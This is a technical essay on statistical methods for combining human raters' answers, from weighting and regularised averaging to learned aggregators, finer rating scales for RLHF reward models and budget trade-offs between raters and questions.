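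In practice the weights have to be learned, and Kagrecha and colleagues tested ways of doing this with groups of 10, 20 and 30 raters. Predict-each-worker had a lower error than plain averaging for every group size and every amount of past data. With a lot of data, it did as well as EM and the ideal weights. With less data, EM was somewhat better, though the two were about equal when there were no past questions to learn from.

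The baseline was a plain average, with no prior. Before there are any past questions, predict-each-worker gives everyone the same weight and gives the prior a weight of 2/(K + 2), so it is the same as regularised averaging. With ten raters, adding the prior reduces the mean squared error from about 0.20 to 0.17, so some of the measured advantage for small groups must come from the prior. But regularised averaging would still need 98 raters to match a plain average over 100, so the prior doesn't explain why 20 raters were enough.

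### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have tried covariance weights on real forecasts for decades, with much less success. *Forecast combinations* describes large comparisons in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that used them, the opposite of the simulation's result. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination of forecasts came third for yearly data.

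Estimation error is one explanation. A covariance matrix for 20 raters has 210 different entries, and the best weights can be very sensitive to them. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) gives an example of two forecasts for which equal weights happen to be optimal, so estimating the weights only adds noise.

Even optimal weights may improve little on a simple average. According to the summary in *From Many Models, One* (2025), Elliott and Liao (2025) find in *Combining Forecasts* that the gain in realistic situations can be small even before accounting for estimation error. This makes sense if forecasters use similar data and methods. When all forecasters have the same error variance and all pairs have the same correlation, the best weights are equal, however high that correlation is.

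Crowdworkers probably differ more in care and knowledge than professional forecasters do, so weighting them might help more. The simulation can't settle this, because the size of the differences between its raters was an assumption.

### When the model of the raters is wrong

The main objection to these methods is that a wrong model of the raters can do worse than no model. Kagrecha and colleagues attribute this objection to *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022), but its theorems are about a slightly different problem. The paper considers a classifier that learns from examples, each with yes-or-no labels from m raters. The classifier can train on all of the labels or on one majority vote per example.

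If the classifier's assumptions about how raters produce labels are right, using all the labels is better than using majority votes. In a standard case with m raters, the variance of the classifier's error falls in proportion to 1/m with all the labels and 1/√m with majority votes, so a hundred raters reduce it about 100-fold instead of 10-fold. If the assumptions are wrong, the variance with all the labels stops falling as raters are added, while the variance with majority votes keeps falling at its slower rate. These results don't concern rater weights directly, but wrong assumptions can also hurt weighting, as with the two raters whose real correlation was 0.5 and not 0.9.

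Kagrecha and colleagues reply that neural networks make far fewer assumptions than the simple models in that work, so wrong assumptions harm them less. Cheng and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that estimating each rater's reliability and labelling behaviour from the data can restore the faster rate.

The reply is plausible, but the 2024 simulation doesn't test it, because the simulation applied linear models to data that linear models describe exactly. A more flexible model also has more to estimate from the same answers, so it may replace some of the error from wrong assumptions with estimation error. Blending with equal weights limits the damage early on, but the equal weights have less influence as past questions accumulate, whether or not the model is good.

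### Skill when raters disagree about values

Kagrecha and colleagues define the true answer as the average answer of an infinitely large population of raters. This definition is practical because a project can check its estimates by asking more people. But it also defines skill as closeness to the population average, so people with unusual values count as making large errors however carefully they answer.

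Suppose 80% of a population answers +2 and 20% answers −3, so the average is +1. Majority answers are 1 point from the average and minority answers are 4 points from it. If gaps of this size recur across questions, weighting by 1/variance gives each minority rater a sixteenth of a majority rater's weight. In a group of eight majority and two minority raters, a plain average gives exactly +1, while the weighted average is about +1.9. The weighting removes nearly all of the minority's influence and makes the estimate of the population's average worse.

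Using correlations can create the opposite problem. Suppose raters form two blocs, and members of each bloc answer almost identically. The two blocs' opinions vary independently of each other from question to question, by similar amounts. Predict-each-worker then gives the blocs about the same total weight regardless of size, so if one has eight raters and the other has two, each member of the small bloc counts about four times as much as each member of the large one. This can be sensible for factual questions, since eight people who read the same mistaken article provide roughly one piece of evidence. But a survey of opinion should count all eight people who share a value.

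It is also hard to tell sincere dissent from carelessness by the answers alone. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common reliability scores on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified likely spammers. In one, 123 people rated potentially harmful language, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers answered a survey about their work.

In the survey, removing the lowest-scoring raters never separated spammers from genuine raters more accurately than removing nobody. On the harmful-language data, two of the scores helped a little when used to remove only a few raters. With any of the three scores, removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answer away from that of the genuine raters, and the people removed were often ones who simply disagreed. Such scores work best against raters who click at random, but most of the real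 spammers were statistically indistinguishable from genuine raters, and the ones who stood out tended to keep giving the same answer. On a divisive question, someone who always clicks the most popular answer will agree with other raters more often than a sincere dissenter does.

Repeating a question, as in the Thai survey, measures carelessness without comparing raters with the majority, but a spammer who always gives the same answer would pass. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as test questions with a clear right answer and the time a rater spends on each answer.

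Correlations between raters can also help to distinguish dissent from carelessness, because dissenters with a common outlook agree with each other, while a careless rater's answers are uncorrelated with anyone else's. Chhan and colleagues found that their eigenvector weights could identify simulated raters who consistently wanted something different from the rest, though the method assumes that a majority of raters share one goal.

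*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) drops the assumption of a single true answer. In a simulation of 150 raters, about a fifth of them in a minority group, Dawid–Skene and similar models recovered fewer of the minority's true answers as the two groups disagreed on more questions. The paper's own model estimates one true answer for each group and measures each rater's competence only against their own group. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the real values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single truth.

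The model's main drawback is the data it needs. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five answers per question were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, matching that accuracy would have taken more than 15. The model also needs to be told which group each rater belongs to, and disagreement has to follow the lines between those groups. On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on the model's output predicted each demographic group's answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes or on the raw answers. On ratings of offensiveness there was no significant difference, which Ivey and colleagues attributed to disagreement that didn't follow demographic lines.

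## A test of regularised averaging against a learned aggregator

The 2024 simulation used assumed values for the raters' skills and the links between them. A year later, Kagrecha and colleagues tested a learned aggregator on real answers and compared it with regularised averaging instead of a plain average. The aggregator was a small neural network that learned from past questions how a few people's answers relate to those of another group. To reach the same accuracy as regularised averaging, it needed a little over half as many raters on a five-point scale and almost as many on a two-point scale.

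### The raters and the questions

The test required about forty people to each answer every question, on a scale of about ten points, without seeing each other's answers. No existing dataset was suitable. Popular RLHF datasets have fewer than six raters per question, the opinion surveys that Kagrecha and colleagues considered used scales of four or five points, and people who rate films online can see earlier ratings.

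The researchers hired forty people, mostly students and freelancers, through a Thai online freelance community and paid them more than three times the minimum wage. They rejected one person's answers for using 0 too often on the scale from −5 to +5. The other thirty-nine each answered all 1,020 questions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, wrote ten questions on each of 301 topics listed by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It then scored the questions for clarity and relevance to Thai residents. The researchers kept the best thousand and repeated twenty to check consistency.

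The same model had also screened the topics, with instructions to mark down any that called for religious or ideological positions. Abortion, the paper's example of why fine scales matter, would probably have scored badly. Raters were told to answer 0 on no more than 100 questions, so some probably picked a side on questions where they had no opinion.

The researchers converted the original answers to shorter scales instead of asking the questions again. For the binary version, they changed negative answers to −1 and positive answers to +1, and randomly changed each 0 to one or the other. For the five-point version, they made each new point cover 2.2 points of the old scale and randomly assigned answers that straddled a boundary to one of the two new points. For example, a −3 became −2 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8.

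This keeps the people and their opinions the same across all three scales, so any difference comes from the detail in the answers. But recoding adds some noise, and people who are actually given only two options might think about the question differently.

### How the comparison worked

Kagrecha and colleagues randomly divided the raters into an input group of twenty and a target group of nineteen. Each method was given the answers of K people from the input group and predicted the distribution of the target group's answers. To vary K, they shuffled the twenty and took the first K, so going from five raters to six only added one person. They used thirty random orders for tuning and another thirty for the results.

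The researchers tuned γ separately for each K for regularised averaging. The network receives only the K answers, without the question's topic or wording. It has two hidden layers of 25 units each (50 for the 11-point scale) and outputs a predicted share for every answer. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the questions, about 816, and tested it on the other 204. They repeated this five times so that every question was in the test set once.

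Within each run, a given rater's answers always go to the same network inputs, so the network can learn that one rater is harsh or that two others usually agree. It can also learn which combinations of answers tend to occur when the target group is divided.

The score is the cumulative log loss. If P(y) is the share of the target group at or below point y, Q(y) is the predicted share, and the scale has n points, the loss is

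−(1/(n − 1)) × the sum of [P(y) ln Q(y) + (1 − P(y)) ln(1 − Q(y))],

where the sum runs over every point except the highest. In the earlier three-point example, the forecast of 99% for 0 has a loss of 2.65 and the forecast of 99% for −1 has a loss of 4.95.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them into numbers of raters. They took the loss that regularised averaging reached with a given number of raters and found how many raters the network needed to match it.

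### What the network saved

| Scale | Raters saved by the network | Raters it needs to match 18 with regularised averaging | Rater advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 6% | about 17 | 1.06 |
| 5 points | about 44% | about 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 points | about 54% | about 8 | 2.2 |

These savings are large but well below the rater advantage of 5 in the 2024 simulation, where the baseline had no prior and the ideal weights were known.

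Kagrecha and colleagues then scored only the predicted share of positive answers, which is closer to RLHF because reward models mostly learn from wins and losses. They used two versions of this loss, one that leaves out neutral answers and one that counts each as half a positive answer. With either version, the network needed about 29% fewer raters on the five-point scale and 36% fewer on the 11-point scale.

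These smaller numbers are better evidence for the value of fine scales than the larger ones. In the main test, the task changes with the scale, because an 11-point forecast has ten cumulative shares to get right and a binary forecast has one. With the RLHF-style losses, the task on every scale is nearly the same, which is to predict how many people are on the positive side. On binary data, both versions are identical to the main loss, so the saving is still about 6%. The strength of people's answers therefore seems to help predict how many people are on each side.

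It is less clear that RLHF would benefit this much. The data consists of survey questions, not comparisons of chatbot responses, and the researchers did not train a reward model. They assume that equally accurate summaries of the feedback would produce equally good reward models. RLHF datasets also usually have too few raters per comparison for this kind of network to learn much about how the raters relate to each other.

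Tuning γ makes the RLHF estimate more cautious. Ordinary reward-model training averages the feedback without a prior, which corresponds to γ = 0, but the researchers tuned γ to allow for the regularisation they think developers almost always use when training the reward model itself.

### The argument for a general rule

With a single dataset, the pattern could be a coincidence. Kagrecha and colleagues therefore argue that the advantage of sophisticated methods should generally grow as scales get finer. The argument starts from three premises:

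1. To predict the share at or below some point, regularised averaging uses only whether each answer was at or below that point.
2. The finer the scale, the more the full answers reveal about that share beyond what these yes-or-no versions reveal.
3. With enough past questions and a large enough network, a learner makes the best possible use of the answers it receives.

They then imagine a restricted learner, a network that is given only the yes-or-no versions of the answers. It should do at least as well as regularised averaging, because it makes the best use of the same information. A learner given the full answers should do better still, by a margin that grows with the number of points on the scale. They conclude that the full learner's rater advantage over regularised averaging grows too.

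That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the argument only shows that a lower limit on the full learner's advantage over regularised averaging rises. The advantage itself is the full learner's advantage over the restricted learner multiplied by the restricted learner's advantage over regularised averaging. If these are 1.0 and 1.5 on a coarse scale, and 1.3 and 1.1 on a fine one, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.43, even though the full answers have become more useful.

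In this dataset the gap probably does little harm. On a binary scale the restricted and full learners are the same, and their advantage over regularised averaging was only 1.06, so it had little room to fall further.

The argument depends on the claim that finer answers reveal more about the share. Regularised averaging discards more detail from finer answers, but this loss matters only if the detail is relevant to the share. Kagrecha and colleagues support the claim with their example of the harsh rater, but assume that it holds in general.

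### A case where finer answers add nothing

The assumption fails completely under the conditions, given earlier, in which nothing can beat regularised averaging: interchangeable raters, a Dirichlet prior and no other knowledge of the question. Write M for the prior share at or below some point y, with α again the strength of the prior. If C of the K raters answer at or below y, the population's share at or below y has a Beta distribution with parameters

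αM + C and α(1 − M) + K − C.

The formula depends on C, but not on how those C answers are spread between the bottom of the scale and y, because under a Dirichlet prior the size of each side is independent of how that side divides internally. If most of the negative answers are −5, we learn that negative answers tend to be strong, but nothing about how many people are on the negative side.

For example, the five-point prior used earlier for the polarised question puts a quarter of people at or below −1 and has a strength of five imaginary raters. If eight out of twenty raters answer at or below −1, the best estimate of that share is (5 × 0.25 + 8)/25, or 37%, whether all eight said −1 or all eight said −2.

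Regularised averaging gives exactly this estimate, so even a perfect learner would have a rater advantage of 1, however fine the scale.

How special is this case? Zabell (1984), in *Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate*, completed a proof that the philosopher W. E. Johnson had only sketched. Suppose that raters are interchangeable, that there are at least three possible answers, and that none of them can ever be ruled out. Suppose also that the predicted share of each answer depends only on how many raters gave that answer and on the size of the group. The prediction for answer i must then be

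(nᵢ + kᵢ) / (K + k),

where nᵢ is the number of raters who gave the answer, the kᵢ are constants and k is their sum. This is regularised averaging again, and for a population of unlimited size it implies a Dirichlet prior, as noted earlier, unless every question has the same opinion distribution and the raters' answers teach us nothing.

So on a scale with three or more points, under almost any other kind of prior, the rest of the answers help to estimate the share of at least one answer. With only two options the condition always holds, since the number of noes follows from the number of yeses. This fits the experiment's pattern, but it doesn't determine how large the gain should be.

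Johnson did not think the condition would hold in every practical problem. Zabell also reports that the statistician I. J. Good often preferred mixtures of several Dirichlet priors. A mixture is a natural way to represent a world where only some questions are divisive.

### What makes strength informative

Real opinions can depart from the Dirichlet case in several ways. For example, because some questions are divisive and others ordinary, as discussed earlier, an answer of +2 on a five-point scale should raise the predicted share of people at −2. Regularised averaging lowers that share, just as it would after an answer of 0.

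Strength can also help to show which side is larger. Imagine that half of all proposals are unpopular and half are popular, with these distributions:

| | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular proposal | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Popular proposal | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Three raters answer −1, −1 and +2. If we use only the signs, each negative answer multiplies the odds that the proposal is unpopular by 4, and the positive answer divides them by 4. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the predicted share of negative answers is 68%. If we use the full answers, each −1 multiplies the odds by only 2, and the +2 divides them by 10. The odds become 0.4 to 1, and the predicted share falls to 37%, because the one strong approval outweighs the two mild objections.

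Statisticians often describe graded answers with a model in which this happens automatically. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". A hidden score s represents how much better one response is, and thresholds divide the possible scores into grades. The chance of a grade at or below k is σ(ζₖ − s), where ζₖ is the threshold above grade k and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The single score s determines the chance of every grade, so each answer is evidence about all of them.

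In this model we can calculate how much a finer scale helps. A grade that covers the population's answers from cumulative share u to cumulative share v contributes (v − u)(1 − u − v)² to the statistical information that one answer carries about s. In large groups, the number of raters needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the sum of these contributions over all grades. The table assumes that people use all grades equally often.

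| Number of grades | Information per answer | Raters needed, compared with two grades |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.296 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.320 | 78% |
| 11 | 0.331 | 76% |
| Unlimited | 0.333 | 75% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few extra grades. Extra grades reduce the number of raters needed much more on lopsided questions. If 90% of people are on one side, a yes-or-no answer carries only 0.09 units of information, and a scale with unlimited grades could reduce the number of raters needed by up to 73%.

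This may partly explain why the network saved more under the main loss than under the RLHF-style losses. The main loss includes points near the ends of the scale, where nearly everyone is on the same side and a yes-or-no version of the answer gives little information.

Finally, raters may not be interchangeable. Suppose someone's answers on an 11-point scale always fall between −5 and −1. A binary scale would record them all as "no", making them useless, but a network that has learned this person's habits can treat a −1 as high praise. The gain here depends on both the finer scale and knowledge of the rater.

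All of these departures seem likely in opinion data, so I expect the assumption to hold for most surveys, at least when going from two points to five. Beyond five points, the raters' precision becomes a limit, given how much their answers changed when a question was repeated. Kagrecha and colleagues also suggest that on a hundred-point scale people might answer only in steps of five or ten.

### What the experiment leaves open

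The restricted learner would show how much of the saving comes from finer answers and how much from knowing the raters. Kagrecha and colleagues use it in their argument but don't report running it. Running it would probably have taken little compute, since their experiments take under three minutes on a 64-core machine once the settings are tuned.

The binary result partly fills the gap by showing that knowing the raters helped very little when the network received only which side each person was on. But knowing them could help more near the ends of the scale, because some people never answer −5 or +5. A network could benefit from learning who they are even if it received only yes-or-no versions of their answers. So an unknown part of the 44% and 54% savings may have little to do with finer input.

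The networks for finer scales also had more to learn from. For each question, the 11-point network had to predict ten cumulative shares, while the binary network had to predict one. The extra shares may have helped the 11-point network learn general patterns from only 816 questions. The researchers could have checked this by training each network to predict only the share of positive answers, and varying only the scale of the input.

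Another worry is that the target group was always the same nineteen people. If a new group had answered each question, chance differences between groups would have averaged out over the 1,020 questions. With a fixed group, the network can learn the habits of these nineteen. If they used the ends of the scale less often than the twenty input raters did, for example, the network would learn to correct for this, while regularised averaging could do so only through its prior. The correction would improve the network's score on a fine scale but not on a binary one, which is the pattern the experiment found. A second target group would show how much of the saving carries over to other people.

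The paper's 95% confidence intervals don't cover this possibility. They come from resampling the thirty random orders of the input group, so they show how much the results depend on which of the twenty raters a method used, but not how the results would vary with a different forty people or a different set of questions.

Training the network also requires a target group to answer several hundred past questions, and whether this is worth the effort depends on how many new questions follow. The input raters must have answered those questions too, and a new rater has no past answers for the network to learn from.

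Every rater in the experiment answered every question, which is rare in large projects. Kagrecha and colleagues suggest that if only a few answers are missing, telling the network which ones would be enough. If many are missing, the network may also need information about the raters and the text of the question. The researchers have not tested how much of the network's advantage would remain in that case.

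Methods such as Dawid–Skene and predict-each-worker do not need a target group, but the experiment did not test them. The researchers think such methods could help on fine scales but would not help with binary answers to these questions, since even a network trained with a target group hardly improved on regularised averaging.

### Finer feedback in other experiments

Kagrecha and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which crowdworkers made more accurate forecasts on finer scales, and in which AI systems learned better behaviour from 11-point ratings than from binary ones.

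*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed theory for reward models. They give each label a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie, and train the reward model directly on these numbers. Their one assumption about raters is that the labels are right on average. If 80% of the population prefers response A, the average label should be 0.8, whichever rating scale is used.

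With two labels, 80% of raters must choose 1 and 20% must choose 0 to give an average of 0.8, and the variance is 0.16. With a tie option, 60% could choose 1 and 40% could choose 0.5, which gives the same average but lowers the variance to 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove that these less noisy labels make a reward model less prone to fitting noise. With unlimited data the scale would make no difference, so in their theory it helps only by reducing sampling error.

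The assumption is hard for raters to meet. Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response, so raters have to estimate other people's views, not just report their own. If instead 80% of raters report that they entirely prefer A and 20% that they entirely prefer B, the labels are still right on average, but nobody uses the middle of the scale, so the finer labels bring no benefit.

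To test the theory, Liu and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons and used a large reward model to estimate the probability that each response was better. They sampled labels from these probabilities and trained two smaller reward models on them. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on RewardBench, a benchmark that differs from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
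|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

As in the hidden-score model, most of the gain from adding levels comes from the third level. On new comparisons from the original dataset, accuracy stayed between 93% and 94% whichever labels were used. The simulated raters always followed the theory, choosing either the nearest label below the true probability or the nearest one above it. Real raters would be noisier, so these gains are probably close to the best case.

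The results do suggest that using all the grades raters already give would be an easier first step for RLHF than a learned aggregator. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then treated the top two as the same and dropped comparisons with the other two. Afsharrad and colleagues train on the grades and learn the thresholds from the data. Their method matches or beats simpler ways of using grades on several benchmarks. Neither method needs a target group or a record of who gave which answer.

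Fine grades might also show how much an improvement matters, which no number of yes-or-no comparisons can. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can reliably find the model people like best if its only data is which response they prefer on each prompt. For example, one model might correct a factual error on one prompt while another improves the style on a different prompt. Each wins one comparison, and choosing between them requires knowing how much each improvement matters. This doesn't contradict the theory of Liu and colleagues, which is about predicting the winner of each comparison, not trade-offs between prompts.

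Evidence from human ratings is more limited. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on five-point scales, then converted the toxicity ratings to three-point and two-point scales. Language models they trained on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than models trained on the two-point ratings. But the two-point version left out every neutral rating, so it also contained less data. A larger drop in toxicity also doesn't necessarily mean that a model reflects its raters' views more accurately.

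More detailed feedback can also make a reward model worse. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,000 AI-generated images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people. Their "fine-grained" feedback consisted of AI-generated scores for up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was distorted or matched the nouns in its prompt, rather than ratings on a scale with more points. A reward model that first predicted the attributes and then combined them was worse at predicting people's satisfaction than one trained on the overall ratings alone. When people compared the images that the two models favoured, they chose each model's image about a quarter of the time and were unsure about half the time.

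In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues defined a good image by a fixed rule with three attributes. Training on those three attributes beat training on the overall verdict, and training only on other attributes did much worse. So extra detail helped when it was relevant to the target and the model could use it. The argument about finer scales relies on the same two conditions. Detail can also be slow to collect. An overall judgement took people 53 seconds on average, while individual attributes took between 13 and 56 seconds each.

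## How the gap changes as raters are added

A better method's advantage can be measured as the accuracy it adds for a fixed panel of, say, twenty raters, or as the number of raters it saves someone who has to reach a certain accuracy. As the group grows, one measure can rise while the other falls.

In the earlier worked example, the best γ is 5/(5 + K), and regularised averaging has a mean squared error of 0.20/(K + 5). Suppose a better method does as well with K raters as regularised averaging does with 1.8K, so that its error is 0.20/(1.8K + 5). The network had about this advantage on the five-point scale, but the table is only an illustration because it assumes the same advantage for every group size.

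| Raters (K) | Error, regularised averaging | Error, better method | Difference in error | Raters the better method needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0333 | 0.0294 | 0.0039 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0222 | 0.0164 | 0.0058 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.0080 | 0.0049 | 0.0031 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | 55.6 |

With one rater, both methods rely mostly on the prior, so the difference in error is small. The difference peaks near four raters, then shrinks as both errors approach zero, but the saving in raters is 44% in every row. With 100 raters, switching methods lowers the typical error only from 4.4 percentage points to 3.3, which many projects wouldn't notice. But a project that needs the accuracy regularised averaging reaches with 100 raters could avoid paying for 44 answers to every question.

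### Does the saving last?

In the Thai survey experiment, the gap was roughly constant in relative terms from 2 to 18 raters, the range Kagrecha and colleagues tested. On each scale, the number of raters the network needed rose roughly in proportion to the number that regularised averaging used.

How the gap changes in larger groups depends on why the better method is better. A better prior reduces the number of raters needed by a fixed number rather than a fixed percentage. In the worked example, it was equivalent to five extra raters at any group size. With enough answers, almost any prior has little effect on the result.

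The saving can stay at 44% only if the method gets more information from each answer. Correcting for raters' habits could do this. If stable habits such as harshness account for 44% of the variance among answers to a question, removing them cuts the error due to luck by 44%, whether there are ten raters or a thousand. The network probably benefits from both a better prior and knowledge of the raters, so I expect its percentage saving to fall in much larger groups, though not to zero.

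In the 2024 simulation by Kagrecha and colleagues, weights based on the raters' true accuracies and correlations reduced the number of raters needed to match the accuracy of a plain average. The percentage saved grew with the number of raters in the plain average, reaching about 80% at 100 raters.

This is probably because larger groups can cancel more of the shared errors. If K raters' weights must add up to one, K − 1 of them can be chosen freely, which is enough to cancel K − 1 hidden influences. In the simulation, five raters could cancel four influences, which account for about 76% of the error variance, and twenty raters could cancel nineteen, which account for about 92%. The best weights cancel these influences only partly, because cancelling them completely can require large weights that magnify the remaining errors.

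### More raters mean more to learn

In a real project, nobody knows the raters' true accuracies and correlations. K raters need K weights, which are calculated from a covariance matrix with K(K + 1)/2 distinct entries. That is 55 entries for ten raters and 5,050 for a hundred.

The simulation allowed for this by giving larger groups more past questions. The largest datasets had 1,000 past questions per rater, so everyone in a group of thirty had answered the same 30,000 questions, and few projects have nearly that much data.

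According to Elliott and Liao's formula, if we estimate the weights for K raters by regression on T past questions with known answers, the expected squared error is higher than with the ideal weights by a fraction of about (K − 1)/T. Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights only if the error with equal weights exceeds the error with the ideal weights by a larger fraction than that.

For example, suppose two raters have unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, about 4.2% worse, and it takes 24 past questions for estimated weights to do as well as equal ones. With twenty raters, ten of each kind, equal weights are still about 4.2% worse than the best weights, but there are nineteen free weights to estimate instead of one, so it takes 456 past questions for estimated weights to catch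 up.

A project can manage with fewer past questions if it has less to estimate. If it already knows which ten raters are careful, it only has to estimate how much more weight to give them as a group, and 24 past questions are again enough.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long had trouble beating equal weights when combining forecasts. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). It is a puzzle because the best weights, by definition, can't do worse than equal ones.

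*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) attributes the standard explanation, the estimation cost described above, to Smith and Wallis (2009). This explanation holds only if the potential gain is small, so Elliott and Liao set out to measure that gain.

They used forecasts of real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey. They took every group of three people who had forecast the same quarters more than 40 times, which gave 6,648 groups. On new data, equal weights did better than estimated weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate, and every pair's errors were positively correlated, mostly highly so.

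Elliott and Liao then generated random correlation matrices with those features, assuming that all forecasters were equally accurate and that the best weights were never negative. In the vast majority of cases, equal weights were less than 5% worse than ideal ones. With seven forecasters, estimating the weights from 100 past forecasts makes the combined forecast about 6% worse, and estimating them from 200 makes it about 3% worse. This loss exceeded the gain from ideal weights in nearly all cases with 100 past forecasts and in 90% of cases with 200.

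The main exception is a group enlarged by adding near-copies of existing members. The table shows results for eight forecasters after 100 past forecasts. The errors include 1.0 that no forecaster could have avoided.

| Group of eight | Ideal weights | Estimated weights | Equal weights | Best subset, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 independent, 6 near-copies of each other | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
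| 7 independent, 1 redundant | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

The last column gives results for the subset whose simple average had done best in the past. Averaging this subset is much better than weighting everyone equally when most of the group is redundant, and it is better than estimating eight separate weights in both cases.

They also prove that equal and ideal weights approach the same error as the number of forecasters grows, provided that no single pattern of shared error keeps growing with the group. The proof is about the difference in error, which can shrink to zero even if the percentage of raters saved by ideal weights does not. In economics the difference is usually what matters, because much of the error comes from unpredictable events and remains even with a perfect combination.

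Estimation error may be only part of the explanation. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* argues that the usual way of building combinations leaves statistical tests with little power to detect a better method, so equal weights can look as good as the alternative when they aren't. The 2015 paper also mentions changes over time, which can make weights learned from old data wrong for new data. Weights learned for raters could become outdated in the same way if the raters get tired, learn the task or move on to different topics.

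How much of this applies to raters depends on how much they differ. In the 2024 simulation, the gain was large enough to make learning the weights worthwhile, but among economic forecasters it was only a few per cent. A project with a few hundred past questions and fairly similar raters should probably keep equal weights and a prior, after removing any near-copies if it aims to find a true answer.

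### When a learned aggregator pays for itself

Kagrecha and colleagues work out a case with 10,000 questions. Regularised averaging with twenty raters per question needs 200,000 ratings. They assume the learned aggregator needs 29% fewer raters, the reduction they measured on the five-point scale with the RLHF-style losses. Fourteen raters per question are then enough, which makes 140,000 ratings. Training the aggregator takes another 20,000, because a target group of twenty people must each answer 1,000 of the questions. The total is 160,000 ratings, 20% fewer than regularised averaging needs.

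The aggregator has a fixed training cost and saves six ratings per question, so it breaks even at 20,000/6, or about 3,333 questions. With fewer questions, hiring the extra raters is cheaper.

A project with fewer raters per question needs more questions to break even. If the project would otherwise have used five raters per question, a 29% reduction saves only about 1.5 ratings per question, and the break-even point rises to almost 14,000 questions. For yes-or-no answers, where the network saved about 6%, the break-even point is nearly 17,000 questions even with twenty raters per question.

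The calculation also assumes that the same fourteen people answer all 10,000 questions. An overall judgement took an average of 53 seconds in the image study by Collins and colleagues, and at that rate each person would need about 147 hours. Splitting the questions among more people would bring back the problem of missing answers. Using four separate panels, each with its own network and its own 1,000 training questions, would require 220,000 ratings, more than regularised averaging needs.

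### More raters or more questions?

A team with a fixed budget can also choose between asking more people each question and asking more questions. The best choice depends on what they want to estimate.

Suppose it can afford 1,000 ratings and wants to know the average share of yeses across all the questions it might have asked. With K raters per question it can cover 1,000/K questions, and the variance of its estimate is

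(Kτ² + s²)/1,000.

With the values from the worked example, that is 0.00024 for one rater per question and 0.001 for twenty. One rater per question is best, because a new question also provides information about how questions differ.

We can't measure disagreement with only one rater per question. If 60% of the answers are yes, the population might be split 60 to 40 on every question, or it might be unanimous on every question and say yes to 60% of them. We need at least two answers to the same question to tell these apart, and many more to see how the disagreement is distributed.

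Recent studies of AI evaluation fit this pattern. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models to find the smallest number of human ratings needed to tell reliably which was better. One model's responses came from the same pool of human ratings as the reference answers. The other's were the same, except that 30% were randomly changed. The table gives results for 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety and a large set of social media comments rated for toxicity.

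| Data | What the test compares | Ratings needed | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Most common answer | 5,000 | 40 |
| Conversations | Shares giving each answer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Comments | Most common answer | 2,500 | 1 |
| Comments | Shares giving each answer | 1,000 | 20 |

The best design ranged from 2,500 comments with one rater each to ten conversations with a hundred raters each. On both datasets, comparing the full shares needed more raters per item but fewer ratings overall.

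The study also found that ignoring which rater gave which answer makes a test look more reliable than it is. People bring their habits to every item they rate, so twenty answers from one person are not independent. For the most common answer on the comments, accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

Evaluations have typically used three to five raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) reports that even five to ten are too few for many common measures. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that adding raters usually improved reliability more than adding items, and that 1,000 ratings could be enough if each item had more than ten raters.

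Other work favours spreading ratings out. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's emotion labels predict the labels that the rest of a panel would give. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading a fixed number of labels evenly across items did better than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was statistically significant at 14 of them. On three datasets, the second additional label improved predictions about a third as much as the first, or slightly more.

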